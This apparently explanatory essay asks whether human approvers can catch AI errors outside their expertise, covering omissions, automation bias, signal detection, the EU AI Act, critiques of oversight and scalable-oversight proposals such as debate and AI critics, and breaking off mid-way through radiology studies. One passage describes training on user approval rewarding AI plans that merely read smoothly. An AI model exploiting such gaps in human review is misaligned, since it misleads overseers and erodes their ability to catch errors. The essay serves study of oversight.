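# Whether human approvers can catch AI errors outside their own experience

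## What it takes to catch an error in an AI's work

Many laws and company procedures use human approval as a safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI system may draft, advise or propose an action, but a person, the approver, must consent before anyone uses the output or the action goes ahead. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Human approval can only be a safeguard if the approver can tell a wrong output from a right one, and that ability is most in doubt when the work is outside the approver's experience.

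Suppose a site manager has to sign an AI-drafted hazard assessment for pickling, the acid cleaning of stainless steel welds. The manager has run building sites for twenty years but has never run a pickling job. The draft covers splashes, fumes, gloves, face shields, an eyewash station and the disposal of spent acid, and it reads like the good assessments the manager has signed before. But pickling acid often contains hydrofluoric acid, and burns from it need calcium gluconate gel, which ordinary first-aid kits don't contain. The draft doesn't mention the gel, and nothing in it looks wrong to the manager.

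The case is invented, but the setting is ordinary. NEBOSH's *AI: The great enabler* profiles Lucian D'Arco, a safety manager and early user of AI assistants who oversees 700 workers from 42 trades in Norway. He has long risk assessments and lifting plans to review, and nobody has worked in all those trades. Flawed drafts are also easy to get. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), staff at a Cambridge department asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of an experiment with hydrochloric acid, with no other context, and got a plausible one written for a secondary school. A research chemist would spot that error from the words "School Science Laboratory", but there is no such clue when a draft leaves out a line about gel.

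### The steps of catching an error

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring an AI system requires that the relevant cues be available and that the person notice them and interpret them correctly. The person must then still be able to intervene. For an approver, it helps to divide the process slightly further, into five steps: suspecting that something may be wrong, looking in the right place, producing evidence that would reveal the error, understanding that evidence, and acting on it.

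Anyone can be suspicious in a general way, and a company can order staff to "question every draft". The site manager lacks a more specific kind of suspicion called hazard recognition, which is the ability, learned in the relevant field, to notice that something in a case is dangerous or wrong before any harm is visible. Someone with this ability reads the word "pickling" and immediately thinks of hydrofluoric acid.

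Experience in a field also teaches people where to look. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that novice pathologists reading tissue images looked at regions that stood out visually but were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and returned to them nearly three times as often as experts did. Written drafts also have parts that draw the eye. Michigan Tech's material on AI and workplace safety warns that understaffed teams "edit for style", responding to the grammar and layout of an AI-written procedure without auditing its physical steps. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, people who had found one abnormality in an image also became more likely to miss a second, and experienced readers did so about as often overall as students with no training in radiology. An approver who has just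 corrected a typing error in the glove specification may likewise feel that the checking is done.

The approver also needs evidence. Rereading the draft will not help the site manager, because it would read the same whether or not the gel mattered. The supplier's safety data sheet or a call to someone who pickles steel for a living would help. Some errors produce evidence without anyone looking for it, such as a failed test or a warning light. A silent defect is an error that no failed test, warning or visible oddity reveals, and the missing gel is one until somebody gets burned. To catch a silent defect, the approver has to know what to ask and whom to ask.

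Understanding the evidence also takes field knowledge, though perhaps less than thinking of the question did. A manager who opens the data sheet and finds the gel under "first aid" still has to understand that work should not start without it. Refusing to sign takes the least field knowledge, since it requires authority, time and some willingness to delay the job, but hardly any chemistry. Correcting the assessment does require knowing the chemistry.

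An approver has to complete all five steps to catch an error, so modest weaknesses at each step compound. If the steps were independent, someone who completed each one 80% of the time would catch only about a third of errors (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real steps are surely not independent, since one missing piece of knowledge can cause several to fail, but the calculation shows how a competent and conscientious person can still miss most errors. Researchers have observed programmers failing to complete this sequence.

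### Stated errors and omissions

A stated error is something false or unsuitable on the page, while an omission is something missing that belongs there. If the draft had named hydrochloric acid while the drum on site was labelled hydrofluoric, the manager could have caught the error by comparing the two words. But the gel was missing from the draft, so the manager had nothing to compare. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about AI summaries: an omission leaves no passage to inspect, so the source can support every sentence of a summary that still lacks a condition on which the meaning depends.

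People notice that something is missing by comparing what they see with what they expected to see. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people bar charts in which one entity lacked categories that the comparison entities had, such as a country with no hydropower. When they asked participants only how the entity compared, 31% of answers mentioned anything missing if the comparison was a world average, and 50% if it was a few individual countries. When they asked what seemed to be missing, the figures rose to 88% and 91%. But the comparison bars were on the same chart, so participants could see the gap once they were prompted to look for it. A site manager who asks "what is missing here?" has no such comparison and must remember what should be there. Ben Shoshan and colleagues expect such inference to be fragile in people who know little about the subject.

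A person who has the relevant knowledge may still not use it. Psychologists call the failure to notice missing information omission neglect, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes it as surprisingly hard to overcome. The classic demonstration is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with whole branches removed in some versions and a catch-all branch for "all other problems". Both college students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to the omissions, even though the mechanics must have dealt with the missing causes many times.

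*Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment vs Artificial Intelligence* (Lawani, Hare and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison of hazard assessments made independently by 25 postgraduate students of construction management and ChatGPT for the same job. Together, the students named 21 types of hazard. ChatGPT named 20, omitting ten of the students' hazards and including nine they had not named. An approver could check each of ChatGPT's 20 entries, find them all sound, and sign an assessment with at least ten hazards missing.

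AI systems that review other AI systems' work share the weakness, and for them the evidence is much stronger:

- Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges score a flawed clinical note below its intact twin. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, eight designs of judge reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.
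- In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that had to repair an answer key caught 71–86% of the wrong entries planted in it, but only 10–15% of the deletions.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. All the AI reviewers together missed seven, and all seven were omissions.

It is less clear whether human reviewers show so wide a gap. *For the record*, a review of voice-to-text tools in dentistry and medicine, suggests that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to identify. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, and they infer that the gap is specific to machine judges rather than inherent in reviewing. The two findings can be partly reconciled. Physicians know what to expect in a clinical note, so the experiment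 is weak evidence about reviewers who don't know what to expect in the work they check.

Many omissions are harmless, and it takes knowledge to tell which ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes had accidental omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations (invented content), but only seven omissions and nine hallucinations were given one of the two highest severity grades. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out the same item 21 times in 36.

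### Three ways to be outside one's experience

The phrase "outside one's experience" covers three situations that have little in common.

An approver may have had less practice than others in the same field. One of those 50 emergency-department drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error proves nothing, but one would expect more practice to prevent this kind of lapse. Approvers can also lose an ability they once had through lack of practice, which is called deskilling.

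Twenty more years of building work would teach the site manager little about acid burns, because they belong to another field. Knowledge distance is how far the approver's own field lies from the field of the work under review. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, measured something close to its effect. They gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false premises, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (it was gold). Students missed fewer of the false premises in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

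Some AI errors are of a kind that nobody has seen before. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge and that people often admit ignorance when they make them, so colleagues learn where to look. The early 2025 language models they describe made mistakes scattered across topics and stated them as confidently as correct answers. To the extent that this still holds, a veteran who relies on a sense of where juniors go wrong may check the wrong places in an AI's work.

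Laboratory studies suggest that expertise gives people limited protection against missing things they don't expect. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, a meta-analysis of studies in which something unexpected appears while people attend to a task, found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, researchers hid the image of a gorilla in fingerprints. When it spanned most of the print, nine of 20 novices saw it, compared with two of 20 fingerprint experts. When the gorilla was smaller, the two groups did not differ reliably. Noticing a gorilla in a fingerprint is very different from noticing a flaw in a risk assessment, so these results are only weak evidence about how well experts catch an AI's errors.

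Research on human reliance on AI has mostly not examined these distinctions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments that measured whether people accept AI advice when they should, and 20 of those experiments used novices.

### Automation bias

An approver can miss an error despite having all the knowledge needed to catch it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats this bias as one cause of overreliance, which it defines as the behaviour of adopting a wrong output, whatever the person felt about the machine. The paper gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers knew how to look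 up a case but did not check the citations.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models make automation bias more likely than older software did, because their fabricated content reads as fluently and confidently as everything else they write. Both problems can affect the site manager, who may sign because the draft looks professional, which is automation bias, or may search hard for an hour and still not think of the gel.

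Some procedures are meant to reduce the bias directly. One is independent-first review, which some papers call AI-second, where the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the answer before judging. Independent-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, meaning any procedure that makes a reviewer think before accepting advice. Cognitive forcing can make reviewers use what they know, but it does not give them knowledge they lack, such as knowledge about calcium gluconate.

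### Why overall accuracy misleads

Two rates describe how well an approver does. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the approver rejects or corrects; those the approver lets through are escaped errors. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the approver wrongly rejects or changes. Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who rely too much on a system and miss its errors, and others who trust it too little and override accurate outputs.

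Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An approver with a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2% catches 20 of the errors, misses 30, and wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 correct outputs. The approver therefore makes the right decision on 951 outputs (20 errors caught and 931 correct outputs approved), or 95.1%, compared with 95.0% for someone who approved everything without reading it.

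By that measure the approver's work is worth a tenth of a percentage point, though it has removed two-fifths of the errors. Very different approvers can also reach the same score:

| Approver | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs spoiled, of 950 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Objects once, correctly | 1 | 0 | 95.1% |
| The approver in the example | 20 | 19 | 95.1% |
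| A more searching approver | 40 | 39 | 95.1% |

Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether approval works. It gives spoiled outputs and escaped errors equal weight, and when most outputs are correct, it mainly reflects how good the AI is. The rate of agreement with the AI cannot show whether approval works either. The approver in the example agrees with the AI 961 times in 1,000, but Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement alone does not show whether the person was right to agree.

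Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two influences on an approver's catch rate, sensitivity and threshold. Every output leaves the approver with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets are for a given approver. The threshold is how strong the impression must be before that approver objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who check AI outputs, and call the tendency to object at a given strength of evidence "response bias".

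In the textbook version, both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is then z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The approver in the example has a d′ of −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.8, and the more thorough approver in the table has a d′ of about 2.6.

Suppose the first approver's manager demands more vigilance. Sensitivity stays at 1.8, since the approver has learned nothing new, but the threshold for flagging an error drops until the false alarm rate is 10%. The catch rate rises to about 70%. The approver now catches 35 errors and wrongly flags 95 correct outputs, and overall accuracy falls to 89%. If a missed error can maim someone and a false alarm takes an hour to resolve, the change is worthwhile despite the lower accuracy.

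Instructions to be careful mostly change how readily reviewers object, while knowledge of the field makes them better at telling flawed work from sound work. In Fox and colleagues' study, new wording, voting among judges and automated tuning of the instructions made AI judges object more or less often, but didn't make them usefully better at telling notes with omissions from complete ones. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one partially helped. Reviewers can do that when they have a transcript, but the site manager would first need somebody who knows which facts belong on the list.

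Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and everyday records do not show that. The log in the example would contain 39 objections and 961 approvals, but would not mark which 30 of the approved outputs were wrong. A tester can measure the catch rate by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs, but must account for people missing more errors when errors are rare.

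## Three views of human approval

Organisations rarely know their approvers' catch rates, so the debate over human approval has largely gone on without that evidence. European lawmakers and many oversight researchers consider a competent, trained person with real authority a worthwhile safeguard. Critics reply that approval often gives false assurance and leaves the blame with someone who could not have seen the error. A third view comes from AI safety researchers, who expected AI systems to know more than their users and looked for ways to help users judge the work anyway.

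### A competent person with real authority

The EU's AI Act gives this view its fullest legal form. The current text is the European Commission's *Article 14*, which addresses the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable the people assigned to oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

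- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article requires only awareness of automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls it odd that the law singles out this bias when other biases and exhaustion also matter.

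The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Neither article defines necessary competence or sets a minimum catch rate. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

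None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

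A related duty, on AI literacy, does apply. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but the Omnibus has since softened the rule, and they must now take measures to support that literacy. Under either version, AI literacy doesn't include the knowledge about acid that the site manager with the pickling job needs.

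The manager's drafting assistant may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Omnibus narrows the category of safety components, and its preamble excludes tools intended solely to assist users. If it doesn't count as high-risk, the manager signs because of workplace procedure and general safety law, and the Act's requirement for a competent overseer does not apply.

The Act lists what overseers should be able to do but does not explain when they would succeed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* tries to explain this, starting from the idea that oversight is meant to reduce risk. Its definition sets four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who meets all four is effective, and one who lacks any of them is not.

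Causal power is the ability to change what happens. Overseers lack it if the stop button is broken or their workplace ignores objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough to do the job, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which people lose when they are exhausted or when the task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who has to guard against unfair hiring but also invite only the best-looking candidates may not have fitting intentions, because the two jobs can conflict.

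The site manager can refuse to sign, is alert and doesn't want anyone to get burned. The manager lacks only epistemic access, and only for one line of the draft, but the definition requires all four conditions. The paper also treats causal power, epistemic access and self-control as together amounting to moral responsibility. On that account, the manager is neither an effective overseer of the first-aid section nor responsible for its flaw, though one could still blame the manager for signing without asking anybody.

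People who hold this view still think approval can be partly effective, and that organisations can improve it by training overseers on deliberately faulty outputs, choosing people who know the field, allowing enough time, and selecting the outputs that most need human review. Holding overseers accountable can make them more attentive, but it can also backfire, because someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

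One person doesn't have to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a role that organisations assign deliberately and often spread over several people. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews its flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Under this approach, the site manager would still sign off on the pickling job, but somebody who handles the acid would review the acid section.

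People do sometimes correct an algorithm's errors, as lawmakers hope. Even Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a leading critique of such laws, cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores the risk to children. Those staff were judging the kind of case they dealt with every day. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the wider evidence as mixed and urges critics not to dismiss human oversight before anyone has clarified what would make it effective.

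### Approval as false assurance

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and compared the oversight they require with research on how people perform it. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, so, read literally, they don't apply if a person is even nominally involved. Another fourteen emphasise human discretion, which people have used badly both when accepting algorithms' outputs and when overriding them. Police in London accepted wrong facial-recognition matches, judging matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates and, on Green's reading, mostly made outcomes worse. The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none offers a standard for what counts as meaningful.

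Green's second criticism is that human approval makes flawed systems acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed judges to consider risk scores in criminal sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. The developer of one such tool acknowledged that it makes mistakes and advised staff to override it when appropriate. If people cannot reliably do that, the option to override mainly helps keep a flawed tool in use.

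The critics can accept that approvers catch errors and still object to human approval. In the earlier example, the approver cut the errors in 1,000 outputs from 50 to 30. But suppose experienced staff used to do the work by hand and made 20 errors per 1,000, and the organisation would not have bought the system without an approver to make it acceptable. Then adding the approver has led to ten more errors per 1,000 than when staff did the work, even though the approver catches 20 of the system's errors.

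Green proposes reversing the burden of proof for government algorithms, without banning them or abolishing human oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after approval.

Other critics have named the problem. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because writers use it to make a system look as good as possible without examining what the human does. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which reviewers are part of the procedure but cannot, in practice, judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence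 and authority that the procedure assumes.

The objection becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts that people can oversee a narrow tool, because they only have to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context they know. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so a reviewer has to redo much of it to check it. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours for a case file and a thorough check of the AI's version takes six. The organisation can check thoroughly and save two hours, or skim for ten minutes and save nearly eight. The paper calls it incoherent to promise both the full savings and the full safeguard.

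*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that approvers get worse at the job by doing it, a problem it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user for permission along the way. They produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than users can review them, and after many requests users stop paying close attention. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Both assumptions let through defects that show no obvious sign. The paper also warns of a longer-term loss of skill, following Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes away the practice people need for the moments when it fails.

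Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of user approval. If a tired approver accepts a plan because it reads smoothly, the approval counts as a success in training, and later versions produce more plans that read smoothly. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval doesn't match correctness, and approvers outside their field are more likely to approve for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and propose many remedies, including breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI.

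When an approved output causes harm, someone has to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, cooling water drained away, and the operators made things worse by shutting off the backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident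 and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline attributed it primarily to human error.

The human operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of these accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. With an approval log, investigators have the approver's name on the first day. The site manager's signature is on the assessment, even though the manager could not see the missing gel any better than the technicians could see the overdose.

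*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, *The BMJ*) argues that regulators who recommend that clinicians review AI output are shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to clinicians. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment, while rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right. The endocrinologist knows the field well but has still taken on a risk that the developer created.

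The law professor W. Nicholson Price II goes further. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI, and that the shortage is worst in poorly funded hospitals. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's environment instead of the patients' symptoms. A comparison across hospitals revealed the problem, which a doctor looking at a single X-ray and the algorithm's answer could hardly have discovered.

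Price would therefore give clinicians clear, limited duties for now, with training and support, but would eventually stop relying on their oversight. Regulators would test medical AI on the assumption that its users provide little oversight, and experts would audit random samples afterwards. The Regulatory Review summary stresses that AI that is safe without expert supervision could bring specialist care to places with few specialists, where a system that needs such supervision is of little use.

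### Help for people who cannot judge alone

AI safety researchers came to the question because they wanted to train AI systems on human feedback and foresaw that people would often be unable to give good feedback. Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out this problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Someone could judge the robot's work very well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody has time to do that for each of the thousands of attempts from which the robot learns. Later proposals also dealt with cases where the person lacks the knowledge to judge the work, however long they inspect it.

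Several methods rely on decomposition, which means breaking work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed that a person split a hard question into easier ones, have copies of an AI system answer those, and combine the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use the improved system to answer harder questions the same way. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried a version of decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until it had covered a whole book. People could judge each step without having read the book.

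The site manager could also break the pickling assessment into smaller questions: which acids the product contains, what first aid the supplier's data sheet lists for each one, and whether every item is on site. Answering these requires no experience with acid, and together the answers lead to the gel. Somebody still has to think of the right questions, and the hope is that an AI system can do this or that an organisation can write the questions down once.

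Other proposals have AI systems criticise each other. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and they hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. One side objects to a particular claim, the other defends it with more specific claims, and they continue until the dispute depends on something simple enough to check. If every exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges reduce an argument of 1,000 steps to a single step.

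The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can verify answers to problems in the class NP, those for which a correct answer comes with a short proof. With two debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. The result assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the last small step, but it shows that someone can, in principle, correctly judge answers far beyond those they could work out or even check alone.

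Criticism is particularly appealing for approvers working outside their field because it can state explicitly what a draft leaves out. If a critic writes that hydrofluoric acid burns need calcium gluconate gel and that the draft does not mention it, the manager can check the first claim in the data sheet and the second by searching the draft. Automatic checks can also identify omissions without a critic's argument, for instance by comparing the chemicals in a draft with a database of required first-aid supplies.

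In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing such ideas by "sandwiching", which uses an AI system that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the system using whatever help the researchers are testing, and the experts judge the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people who consulted an unreliable chatbot answered questions better than they or the chatbot did alone. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later tested AI critics on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

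Gaube and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight of AI. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The most ambitious goal is synergy, where people correct wrong outputs and rely on good ones so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The framework also allows for oversight technology, such as software that flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior doctor.

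*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes conformal prediction, a method for dividing decisions between an AI system and a person. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, limiting people to the set has produced more accurate decisions than letting them choose freely. The guarantee is an average over cases like those used to calibrate the system, so it does not ensure 95% on an unusual case, which is often where an approver most needs help.

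Mitchell and colleagues raise a broader version of this view as an objection to their own paper. The objection is that overseers' difficulties are basically a tooling problem, which better explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs will solve. The researchers partly agree, and they propose automatic checks of anything that requires no human judgement and "guardian agents" that would alert overseers whose attention is failing. But they consider tools insufficient, because an explanation can itself be wrong or can anchor the reader to the AI's answer.

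### What would settle the disagreement

The three positions overlap more than they seem to, and much of their remaining disagreement is about facts. Green would accept human oversight that has evidence behind it, Gaube and colleagues warn against the illusion of control, and researchers on scalable oversight still want a person to make the final judgement.

Article 26 is based on the assumption that competence makes a difference. Hardly anyone denies this, but people disagree about how large the difference is. Suppose experience raises an approver's catch rate from 40% to 60%. Of 50 wrong outputs, 20 would then escape instead of 30. That might justify the salary of a more senior reviewer, but not treating that reviewer as the final safeguard on a system whose errors can kill. If experienced people catch nearly everything in their own field, Green's objection is much weaker there, and the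 main task is to assign the right people.

Companies often make senior people the approvers on the assumption that good judgement carries over to other fields. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this, citing research in which experts relied too much on AI slightly outside their expertise, such as experienced developers using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. If they are right, an employer would have to assess competence task by task. A safety manager responsible for 42 trades would then need help from many other people before signing, and the deployer would have to know in advance who should check which outputs.

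That would be expensive, so it matters whether a better procedure or tool could replace the missing experience. Independent-first review can draw only on what approvers already know, whereas AI critics and automatic checks might supply knowledge they lack. But a critic can raise false objections and overlook real flaws, and an approver outside the field may be no better at judging the criticism than the draft. The case for assisted oversight depends on the criticism being easier to judge than the draft, as it is when the critic points to a line in a data sheet.

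A rule that requires competent approvers works only while there are enough of them, and people have mostly become competent by doing the work that AI systems now do. Mitchell and colleagues worry that newcomers who learn a task with an AI agent may never develop the foundations needed for oversight. Price's plan would reduce the demand for expert approvers in clinics, and AI critics might reduce it elsewhere. Some experts would still be needed to audit the samples in Price's plan and to check how well the critics work.

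## How much experience changes what reviewers catch

The best evidence on experience comes from radiology. Radiologists with one year of practice read the same kinds of images as those with twenty, and biopsies or later scans can show who was right. Researchers can therefore give all of them the same wrong AI suggestion and see who corrects it. In these experiments, experience usually helps, but how much depends on the kind of error, and experienced radiologists also let through errors they could have corrected.

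### Senior and junior readers of the same scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later researchers compare their results with. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

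| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced readers, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, corrected five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions, while the inexperienced readers corrected two or three. Dratsch expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers in particular, and was surprised that they also misled the very experienced ones.

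Experience seems to make reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, not just more willing to object. The middle column of the table shows that readers at every level replaced about a fifth of the correct suggestions with a wrong category (20%, 19% and 18%). If those count as false alarms, then d′, which measures the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, was roughly 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the veterans. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 objects to right outputs as often as to wrong ones. These values are somewhat too low, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but then chose another wrong one counts as having missed the error.

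The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which generally means they overstated the likelihood of cancer. On the researchers' scale of bias towards such suggestions, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. In practice, these errors lead clinics to call healthy women back for tests they don't need.

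The exact percentages probably don't carry over to hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, a far higher error rate than that of the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The high error rate may have helped the radiologists catch errors, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The experiment also had no readings without AI for comparison. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be difficult, the radiologists would have rated some of them wrongly anyway.

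In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool that marks possible aneurysms and once without it. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, so the researchers could compare how the same radiologist judged the same spot with and without the false mark.

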